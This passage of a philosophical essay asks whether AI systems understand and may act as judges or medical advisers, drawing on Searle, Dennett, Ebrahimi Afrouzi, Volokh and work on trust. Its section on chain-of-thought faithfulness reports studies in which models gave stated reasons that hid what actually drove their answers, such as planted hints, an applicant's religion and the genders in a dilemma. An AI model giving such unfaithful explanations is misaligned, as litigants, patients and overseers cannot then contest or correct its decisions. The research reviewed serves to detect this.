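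Block answers that his machine doesn't have to exist. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a single conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, but it does little against someone who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence. A stranger who chats in fluent Finnish for an hour could conceivably be making random noises that happen to come out right, but nobody would take that possibility seriously. Likewise, a machine that fits in a building and responds sensibly to whatever people type can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must have some way of producing replies that nobody wrote in advance.

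The philosopher Daniel Dennett put a version of this objection to Block in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on internal processing. He is right, but the concession is small, because Dennett can accept that internal processing matters and still think that, in the actual universe, good enough behaviour shows that it is of the right kind.

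Block suggests that a machine could also converse without thinking by using a table smaller than the giant one, together with some of ELIZA's tricks, and that it might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in a comment under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He thinks language models show that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent. People agree that Block's machine is unintelligent because they can see exactly what it does, and nobody can see so clearly what a language model does. Behaviour is therefore strong evidence of understanding when the test includes cases that nobody could have prepared for, and much weaker evidence when the answers, or something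 close to them, were in the training data.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett also had a rival account of what it is to have beliefs. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. In the intentional stance, one treats it as an agent with beliefs and desires and expects it to do what is rational given those. Someone playing against a chess program naturally takes the intentional stance. They treat the program as wanting to keep its queen and seeing the threat, and predict that it will probably move the queen.

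For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour from the intentional stance across a wide range of situations, and there is no further inner fact about whether it really believes anything. Searle had ridiculed the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that even thermostats have beliefs, and argued that any theory implying this is false. Dennett treated the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold adds almost nothing to saying that its switch closes at 18 degrees, but we could not hope to predict what a doctor will do without mentioning beliefs.

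If a medical system believes that numbness in the groin is an emergency, it should react the same way when a patient says that the toilet seat feels strange, and it should ask about trouble passing urine. It should not send someone to hospital because their jaw is numb after a visit to the dentist. If these predictions and many others like them come true, Dennett would say that the system has the belief. If it reacts only to the word "numb", it does not have the belief, and people should go back to thinking of it as a device with a trigger.

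On Dennett's view, understanding comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it without considering consciousness. Block's machine is a problem for this view because the intentional stance would predict the machine's replies very well. Dennett's proposal about search excludes the machine, but only by considering how it works, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there is nothing more to belief than successful prediction. A defender can reply that nobody will ever encounter such a machine, so the stance won't mislead anyone in practice.

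### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

These old arguments came up again in *Nature* in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their argument is essentially the other-minds reply. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they say that people infer each other's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should do the same with machines.

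They take general intelligence to be competence across many domains, with depth in each. It doesn't require perfection, since no human is perfect. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as gold-medal results at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because few people reach it.

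They answer the objection that language models have no model of the world by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A philosopher commenting on Daily Nous pointed out that this conflicts with Searle, because a good enough rulebook would let the man in Searle's Chinese room answer such questions too. They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi would still have been intelligent if it only ever answered questions. This seems a fair answer where judgement is concerned, because a judge decides only the cases that other people bring.

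Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and set out their case at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. They say this doesn't show abstract or flexible reasoning beyond that task. They also cite an experiment from Quattrociocchi's group in which models often matched people's ratings of news sources while relying on different criteria. In their view, language models are increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligence, which is not the same as having intelligence.

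One argument for this view is that success on a test may not carry over to different conditions, especially if developers have trained a system for the test. This is a serious worry, but it is about behaviour, so Chen and colleagues could address it with more varied tests. The second argument, that a statistical approximation can't be intelligence, is weaker because it describes how a system learned without establishing what it learned. A network trained only to predict the next digit in worked sums would do best by learning to add. If it always got the right answer by carrying the tens, it would be odd to say that it was merely approximating addition.

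Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as comparable black boxes. He says only people are black boxes, because engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. In his view, this is enough to explain what the models do without adding understanding. No alternative explanation is available for what people do, and the concept of intelligence came from humans in the first place.

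However, knowing that a model predicts tokens explains its diagnosis about as well as knowing that neurons fire explains a doctor's. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors whom Vannacci criticises, told Johnson that developers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. The argument would also imply that people had never understood anything if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, and nobody would accept that conclusion. Vannacci says he would need to see behaviour that a model's known mechanism cannot fully account for. But everything a model does comes from its mechanism, so it is hard to see what could meet that standard.

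Maudlin makes a more modest version of the point. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people had been making convincing fakes. Similarly, people who know that a system learned from an enormous amount of human writing should be slower to infer understanding from the fact that it writes like a human. That seems right. It is a reason to examine such systems more closely, perhaps by looking at how they work inside, and some may still turn out to understand.

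### The seven "fault lines"

The fullest statement of the critics' view is *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared two months before the exchange. In it, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that language models do something different at each.

| Fault line | What people do, on this account | What language models do, on this account |
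|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a whole situation | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have neither |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer |
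| Value | Care about the result and live with the consequences | Predict words, with nothing at stake |

The authors support this by describing how models write. Given the text so far, *c*, a model assigns a probability P(*w* | *c*) to every token *w* in its vocabulary. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The authors call this a random walk on a graph and say that it distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones.

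The description is accurate, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because it applies however the model arrives at the probabilities. If the text so far is "17 × 24 =", a model might give "408" a high probability because it has seen that calculation before or because it has done the multiplication, and either way it can be described as a walk on a graph. A doctor dictating a letter could also be described by assigning a probability to each next word, and this wouldn't show whether the doctor was thinking.

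The seven contrasts vary a good deal in strength. The one about parsing compares a person's finished interpretation of a scene with the first mechanical step in a model, but light arriving at a human eye has no meaning yet either. The contrasts about causes and uncertainty concern what models can do, so tests can refute them. For instance, on the uncertainty contrast, a model's "I'm not sure" is only a form of words, and researchers can check whether models write it more often when they are about to be wrong. The contrasts in motivation and value are harder to dismiss, since a model could give excellent advice about back pain and have nothing to lose if the patient never walked again. But they support the view that a judge should have something at stake, which isn't necessary for understanding a case.

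The authors call the resulting condition "epistemia", in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence. They say it persists even when the answers are correct, because users receive a conclusion without doing the work of justifying it. Patients who take a doctor's word skip that work too, but the supposed difference is that the doctor has done it for them. The complaint therefore depends heavily on the claim that a model never does any such work, and mathematics is a good place to test that claim.

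### What AI's original mathematics shows

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model proved that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, the technology site The Decoder reported that month.

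Quattrociocchi and colleagues had already discussed AI solutions to other problems posed by Erdős. They said some of these had stayed open because few people had worked on them, and the models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques at speed. The unit distance conjecture was among the most famous problems in its field, so obscurity can't explain this result. Much of what human mathematicians do is also recombining existing techniques. Fast searching isn't always a sufficient explanation either. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, to the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra. He noted that it was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

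These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have written. They also refute the fault-lines paper's claim that models lack any genuine reasoning, at least if reasoning means deriving new conclusions from premises. The training data contained no correct disproof of Erdős's conjecture for a model to imitate, and a long proof fails if one step is merely plausible. The objection that this reasoning isn't genuine because nobody experiences it is a claim about consciousness.

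No achievement by a machine, including the disproof, could count against Searle's argument. A man in a room could carry out by hand every calculation that led to the disproof and learn no geometry. But this also means that the argument gives no reason to expect machines to fail at anything, so a patient or litigant who wants to know how a system will perform can learn nothing from it.

The critics' more practical claim, that success in one area doesn't guarantee success in another, still holds too. It is also the main difficulty for Chen and colleagues. The disproof supports what they say about depth, and arguably belongs in the highest of their three tiers. But when a person proves a famous theorem, others can safely assume that the person can also follow a story or notice that a question makes no sense, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They may not go together in a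 machine that learned differently. Inferring general intelligence from behaviour therefore takes more evidence, from more kinds of task, for a machine than for a person.

Mathematics also differs from the work of judges and doctors because other people, and often computers, can check a proof. A model can try a thousand approaches and discard the ones that fail. Choosing which approach to try still takes judgement, but the check at the end catches the bad choices. There is no similar check for whether a landlord acted reasonably, so a tenant who loses to a plausible but bad argument may never find out that it was bad.

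## The view that a decision must rest on the reasons given for it

Suppose a machine rules correctly against a tenant and gives good reasons, in an opinion that a human judge would have written word for word. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), the legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi argued that the tenant would still have a complaint, because the reasons in the opinion would not be the reasons why the tenant lost. Unlike many objections to AI judges, this one would apply even if the judge never made mistakes.

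The argument relies on the difference between a decision's causes and its rationale, meaning the considerations that justify it. If a judge rules against a tenant because the lease forbids dogs and the tenant keeps one, the lease is part of the rationale. The judge's bad mood might also be a cause of the ruling, but it doesn't justify the ruling.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

Dennett imagined Martians who were such good physicists that they could predict the day's closing share prices by tracking particles. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes one of them a judge. In a universe that runs strictly on physical laws, the Martian works out exactly which ink marks a human judge would have left on the page and issues that document as its ruling. A second creature, the syntax monster, lives in a universe where patterns in existing texts fix every future text. It works out the human judge's opinion,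 word for word, from the parties' briefs and a vast body of other writing.

Say the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian could only answer that particles were arranged in such a way that, if a human had been judging, this ruling would have come out of the court's printer. The monster could only talk about which strings of letters tend to follow which. Neither answer gives Tom any reason to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks he could reasonably leave "with a chuckle and impunity". A human judge would do no better by answering only that judges are harsher before lunch. (Researchers dispute that finding, but the argument doesn't need it to be true.)

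The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A valid legal decision needs the right rationale as well as the right result.
2. An AI system bases its output on correlations in data.
3. A correlation does not answer the question of why somebody ought to do something.
4. So an AI system cannot make valid legal decisions, however accurate it is.

This argument applies only to some uses of AI. The monster could replace an economist, for example, because an economist's forecasts rest on correlations anyway. The argument also doesn't depend on Searle's, since Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to grant that the machine understands every word of its opinion, and even that it is conscious.

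### Whether a valid decision needs a rationale

The first premise is easy to satisfy. A judge can do so by mechanically applying a rule, even a pointless one, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least the right kind of answer to Tom's question. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that even a tyrant's whim would qualify, though it would rarely justify anything. Judge Hal, the imaginary program that applies stated rules, also seems to qualify, so the argument concerns systems that learn from data.

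Volokh would reply that the machine's opinion does contain a good justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that a justification added afterwards is not enough, because in many cases the law allows more than one result, and one of those results is the right one partly because it came from a process people could defend in advance. People can defend deciding cases on reasons, but they could not defend deciding them by the positions of the planets, even if a gifted writer then produced a persuasive opinion for each ruling.

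That is a fair point about planets, which have nothing to do with who should win, but it applies less clearly to a program with an excellent record. Its supporters could defend it in advance by pointing to its accuracy, low cost and equal treatment of rich and poor. Someone could find these reasons good enough for adopting the program without thinking that the program itself reaches its decisions through reasons.

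Juries are a further difficulty for this view, because jurors deliberate in secret, may vote the same way for different reasons, and don't explain their verdict. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and is not sure he can answer it. One possible reply is that juries decide only facts, which need no justification of the kind Tom wanted, but this would let machines serve as jurors. Another is that each juror still has reasons, even if nobody hears them. If neither reply works, he would limit the argument to trials without a jury.

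### Neurons, correlations and reasons

One objection to the second and third premises is that a human judge's decisions come from neurons firing, which doesn't justify anything either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that this compares different levels of description. A judge's neurons correspond to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, while the judge's reasoning corresponds to the machine's statistical processing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that the machine has only correlations at the level where the judge has reasons.

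He is right that the retort mixes levels, but his reply assumes that statistics is the highest level at which a machine can be described. "Correlation", like "statistical approximation", describes how a network learned, not what it learned. There may be a higher level at which the network represents that the landlord gave notice late, applies the rule that late notice is invalid, and therefore decides for the tenant. Researchers found something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a patient's symptoms. The Martian and the monster lack such a level only because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that they do.

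He also says that mental life cannot be reduced to neurons, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to its circuits. This distinction is hard to defend, because a Martian who tracked every electron in a chess computer would not know that the computer was protecting its queen, just as it would not know that brokers were selling shares.

His last defence is that all such systems only predict, and that talk of them deciding is a metaphor. A program that removes hate speech from a website, for example, predicts which posts a human moderator would flag. He is right that predicting a judge's ruling is different from judging. If Chris had bribed the human judge, the Martian would have predicted the bribed ruling and issued it. But not every AI system works by predicting people. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture can't have been predicting a mathematician's disproof, since no mathematician had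 one. Developers can train a model on mathematical problems by rewarding correct answers, regardless of what a person would have written. Developers have few ways to check answers in law, so a legal model that learned mostly from human opinions and approval may be closer to the syntax monster than a mathematical model is.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann (2026) draws the line better in *Putting reasons back into reasoning*, by treating reasons as one kind of cause. To infer a conclusion is to accept it because one takes something else to be a good reason for it, and that reason must actually cause one to accept it. Gubelmann imagines a set of sentence pairs in which the two sentences contradict each other exactly when the first contains a negation and the second doesn't. A network that only checked for negations would do as well on these pairs as a person who understood contradiction, but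 it would not be inferring anything.

Gubelmann doubts that a purely neural system can do more than this kind of smart guessing, and hopes for more from systems that combine networks with formal logic. Part of the argument for that doubt is that even "reasoning" models work by predicting tokens, but this argument confuses levels again. The definition is still useful because it lets experiments inform the dispute. If a machine rules for the tenant because the notice was late, its ruling should change if the notice was on time and stay the same if someone only rewords the brief.

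### Following a rule

Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, doubt that a machine could meet even the low standard of applying a rule. They imagine that surgeons in London operate on the injured Chief Justice of the United States, John Roberts, and discover that he is a robot. Its makers gave it the ability to learn but no political agenda, and then left it alone. It went to Harvard Law School, rose through the profession and wrote landmark opinions. Kerr and Mathen accept that such a machine might do everything a judge does, but think it may be unable to follow rules or to see them from the inside, as judges should.

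Kerr and Mathen rely on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his best-known example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, believing that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule more fully, but the pupil could misread that explanation too. Studying the words of a rule is therefore never enough to learn how to follow it. People learn by growing up among others who apply the rule, correct their mistakes and share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Wittgenstein called this shared background a form of life. In a passage that Volokh quotes, Kerr and Mathen argue that a machine doesn't share this history because it has had no childhood or adolescence. They add that someone who follows a rule must also treat it as something one ought to obey.

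Volokh answers that "rule-following is as rule-following does", which is the point of his comparison between Judge Hal and Judge Robby.

Wittgenstein's example gives some support to both sides. It shows that a long run of correct answers doesn't prove a pupil has grasped the rule, since this one got everything right up to 1,000 and would have passed a test that stopped there. But it also suggests that grasping a rule consists less in having a private inner state than in taking part in a practice where others can correct you. The robot Chief Justice did that for decades. A language model has also done it to some extent, in an unusual way, by learning from people's writing and corrections. Judges also don't always share the background of the people they judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who rejects this objection to AI judges, points out that colonial judges could still judge communities they didn't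 belong to.

The remaining issue is normative weight. A human judge who notices that an earlier ruling broke a rule will usually regard it as a mistake. A machine could also flag the ruling and correct it, and that would be enough for Volokh. Kerr and Mathen would also want the machine to care that it had been wrong, but that demand is more about who should judge than about how rules work.

### Sincerity

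Volokh would require an AI judge to give reasons that support its result, but not to report how it actually reached that result. Such a report might only describe mathematical operations on numbers, which would mean nothing to the parties. He thinks that human judges also often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another, and that they react first and then write an explanation they hope will persuade.

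He admits that people value sincerity in judges. They would condemn a judge who said, "I ruled this way because it was likeliest to please the voters, and I want to be re-elected." An AI judge has no career to advance and no real views to hide, so he thinks it can be neither sincere nor insincere.

However, the AI judge that Volokh proposes picks whichever result has the opinion most likely to persuade a chosen group of readers. If a tenant asked it why they lost, the truthful answer would be "because I could write a more convincing opinion for your landlord". The judge who wants to please the voters would have to give a similar answer, although the AI judge's readers are retired judges and it has no selfish motive. Volokh can reply that retired judges, unlike voters, are persuaded mainly by good law. If that is true, the program's real reason and the reasons in its opinion will usually support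 the same result, but they will still be different reasons.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi says we know for certain that an AI judge's stated reasons are not its real ones, whereas we can only suspect this of a human judge. Experiments suggest that he is too confident in both claims.

### How well people know their own reasons

In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position when asked why. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

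Choosing between identical stockings is unusual because there are no good reasons for the choice to report. A judge applying a statute to a lease has plenty of real reasons available. Even so, Volokh cites evidence that judges' feelings about the litigants often affect their rulings in ways the law doesn't allow, and few opinions mention them.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful

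Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They can test this by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, some of which appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

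A keyword count found such acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. That difference matters because a litigant would normally receive only the answer. These percentages are approximate, though, and Young also found that three methods of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Planted hints are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a judge's work. They gave seven models pairs of applications for jobs, loans and university places that differed in one respect, and looked for factors that changed decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. Where the decision changed, it cited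 religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, although the figures were the same. The effect is small, so religion made no difference to most applicants. But anyone who read either explanation alone would have found it sensible.

Another approach is to test when the model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing, and compared these predictions with those a second model made from the text alone. On easier questions, which mostly needed recall, the program could often predict the answer near the start, while the model went on writing as if it were still undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable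 from the text and from the internal activity at much closer to the same time. Changes of course and sudden realisations in the text occurred almost entirely in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot.

This result is mildly reassuring for courts, because appealed cases tend to be hard. It also counts against the claim that a model's stated reasons are never related to its answer.

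The evidence from medicine is more discouraging, but it comes mostly from small or older models. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically meaningful details in exam questions. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B about preventing chronic instead of acute mountain sickness, it still reasoned about the acute kind and gave the same drug. Across 11 open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. This figure probably overstates the problem, because two clinicians found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, and a good doctor might also ignore a detail that doesn't affect the answer. The stronger evidence is that the models' accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the models' reasoning or told them to answer without any.

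A patient may care less about whether an explanation is a true history than about whether it shows what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in age. Other models predicted the answer to the second case, first without and then with the explanation that the tested model had given for the first. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

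gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

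However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

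It is not clear that better models will solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change, and larger models succeeded much more often. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading companies' models they tested, the newest of which date from late 2025. Looking inside the model is not yet a dependable substitute. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which prompt changes would alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone.

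### What a litigant or patient loses

An appeal usually challenges the reasons given in the opinion. Suppose a program rules for the landlord because, according to its opinion, the tenant paid the rent late three times. The tenant then proves that the payments arrived on time. If late payment decided the case, the ruling should change. But if the program was really responding to the confident wording of the landlord's brief, it may rule the same way again and give another reason. The tenant can't object to the influence of the wording because the opinion doesn't mention it. Similarly, a loan applicant who is given the wrong reason for a refusal could spend a year paying off debts that didn't affect the decision.

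The patient with back pain also loses the chance to correct a mistake. If the stated reason is that nothing suggests nerve damage, but the decision was actually based on the patient's age, mentioning a numb groin may not change it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers whether human judges could solve the problem for litigants by deciding appealed cases afresh. He thinks this would make the machine redundant, because everyone who lost would appeal on the ground that its decision had no rationale. That seems unlikely, since a legislature that had just approved AI judges would probably not allow appeals on that ground. He is more convincing when he warns that overworked judges would be tempted to adopt whatever justification the machine had written.

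The tenant could still benefit from the kind of rerun Volokh suggests for detecting bias. The court can run the case again without the late payments, or with a plainer brief, and see whether the ruling changes. This need not be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent investigate odd behaviour this way, and each investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost about one or two dollars. In one case, a model misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent replaced the labels "max" and "min" with "a" and "b", so the labels had evidently misled it. A tenant with access to such tests could learn more about what decided the case than from most human judges' opinions. But the tests would only cover factors somebody thought to vary, and the tenant would still need a legal argument that the deciding factor should not have counted.

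## The view that it matters who decides

Some people would refuse to let a program judge them even if tests showed that its stated reasons really did decide its cases and that its rulings were as good as any judge's. They think that certain decisions, and certain kinds of care, have to come from a person. Kerr, who helped imagine the robot Chief Justice, said in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* that "the process is the point of the exercise."

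Elections are a familiar case in which people care who decides. If a machine could predict exactly how every citizen would vote, it could identify the winner at a much lower cost than an election. Most people would still want to vote, because they want to make the decision themselves. The dispute is about whether it matters in a similar way who judges people or looks after them.

### Relying and trusting

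In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. She argued that people who trust someone rely on that person's good will towards them, not only on the person's habits, fears or other motives. For example, after someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers with nowhere else to go will still buy food there. They rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them.

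Baier's other example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Someone who trusts can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers often forgot the second half of that phrase and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. A doctor who forgets to pass on a test result has let the patient down, but "betrayal" would be too strong.

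Trust also gives the other person some discretion. Someone who confides in a friend expects her to listen and keep the secret, but leaves her to judge how to respond. She would still overstep if she tried to fix the problem without asking. Discretion makes trust relevant to machine judgement, because people need judgement most when they can't say in advance exactly what should be done.

Some philosophers deny that trust depends on good will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, they object that people trust strangers without assuming the strangers wish them well. Some think trust is an expectation that people will do what they ought to do. Others think it is simply a prediction that relying on someone carries little risk.

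Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. He accepts that people can have confidence in a machine, that it can be competent, and that they can be vulnerable to what it does, but he considers this only reliance. In his view, trust also requires that the other party could betray you, and that they act from good will or from a sense of what they owe you. He holds that a machine cannot meet these conditions because it has no feelings towards anyone and nobody can hold it responsible. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to medicine, citing the philosopher Karen Jones, who held that when we trust someone, we expect that person to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them.

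Ryan limited his argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, because in 2020 anything more general was speculative. Today's language models can do far more, but that doesn't mean they care about anyone. The argument still applies to them unless they turn out to have feelings or be able to take responsibility.

People don't keep to this distinction in ordinary speech. They talk about trusting Google Maps, or not trusting a robot vacuum cleaner (Viehoff 2023). But the choice of word matters less than what a patient loses by relying on a machine without trusting it. If many tests show that a machine gives good advice about back pain, reliance may be all the patient needs, as it is with a thermometer. Goodwill matters more when something unplanned happens. A doctor who cares about a patient might phone in the evening because a detail in the patient's story bothered her. A machine could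 also follow up on odd details, perhaps more reliably. But it could not give the patient the knowledge that somebody had been worried about them, which some patients would value a good deal and others hardly at all.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

One reply to Ryan is that people already trust things that are not persons. In *Public Trust* (2013), Townley and Garfield point out that people trust institutions as well as friends and colleagues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would say that such trust makes sense only if it resembles trust between persons. Trust in a hospital does resemble it, because the people who run the hospital know that patients depend on them and can respond to that. If they hid the hospital's infection rates, a patient who found out could reasonably feel betrayed.

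Patients could trust the people who build and run a medical program in the same way. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself, the organisations behind it, and the wider system in which people use it. Ryan rejects only trust in the technology itself. He worries that calling the machine trustworthy will divert responsibility from its developers and users. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further and called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, though other philosophers have tried to adapt theories of trust to cover machines.

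A patient can trust the developers, since developers can betray people. A company that sells scanners could secretly train its program to recommend more scans. But the developers have never heard of the patient with back pain. The machine decided what to advise, and it can't betray anyone. So the patient can trust the company to have built the program honestly, but can only rely on the program for the judgement itself. In an ordinary hospital, the patient can trust both the institution and the doctor who makes the judgement. A doctor who checked the program's advice and took responsibility for it would restore some of that trust.

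### Role-reversible judgement

The usual reason for keeping humans involved is that they catch mistakes machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect this reason to become less convincing as machines improve, so they look for one that would still apply if a machine judged better than people.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson start from the idea that citizens of a democracy are equals who govern themselves. So, they argue, anyone who judges others should be liable to be judged in turn, so that the people involved could in some meaningful sense swap places. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone lives under the same law and could later be a defendant, which gives the juror a reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I". They conclude that a machine, however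 accurate, should not be a juror or a judge until machines can also be defendants.

Human judges often face little risk of swapping places with the people they judge, which is a difficulty for this argument. A rich judge who evicts a tenant will probably never rent a home again, and a male judge who upholds a restriction on abortion will never need one. It is hard to say how remote the possibility can become before it stops being meaningful. Still, a judge can be arrested or sued, and nothing comparable can happen to a program.

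Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to stop judges from favouring themselves. People who are exempt from a law have less reason to keep it fair, so it makes sense to require human judges to live under the laws they apply. A program with no interests of its own may not need that restraint, although the company that owns it might.

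This reply works well if the purpose of role-reversibility is to prevent abuse, but less well if the purpose is self-government, because a machine judge would have power over citizens without being one of them. Still, people don't usually feel ruled by traffic lights, and citizens who had voted to adopt the machine, and could vote to remove it, might reasonably say that they were still governing themselves.

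In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A judge might look at a young thief, remember being young and foolish, and impose a sentence shorter than the maximum the law allows. Volokh would point out that a program could impose the same sentence. A defender of mercy can answer that the program would only be showing leniency, because mercy requires somebody who is entitled to punish and chooses to hold back.

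That seems to be a real difference, but mercy that comes from fellow feeling can also be unfair. A judge may find it easier to feel for a thief who reminds them of themselves than for one who doesn't.

### Being heard by a human

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that the dignity of having humans hear one's case is a necessary part of justice. This is easiest to see in a criminal trial, where a defendant may want to explain themselves to someone who knows what it is like to feel ashamed or to fear prison. A criminal sentence also expresses blame, which seems to require someone who blames. A parking machine could print "you have done wrong" on every ticket without anyone having blamed the drivers.

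Volokh accepts that some people will object to AI judges on grounds of dignity, and that if the public won't accept such judges, this may be reason enough not to have them, even if the objection is irrational. But he expects people to get used to the idea. He cites polls on in vitro fertilisation, which 26% of Americans approved of in 1969 and 60% in 1978. This may be a good prediction, but it doesn't show that people who came to accept AI judges would be right to do so. (Experiments on how fair people find machine decisions have the same limitation.)

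Volokh's main reply is that a judge's personal qualities are means to an end. American federal judges swear to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich". An oath, fear of God or a sense of honour would not move an AI judge, but if tests showed that it treated rich and poor equally, Volokh thinks it would achieve everything the oath is for. He adds that people can accept this without judging right and wrong by results. A philosophy department full of Kantians, who think that morality depends on duty, could still choose whichever hiring process found the best Kantians.

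### A right result with nobody to answer for it

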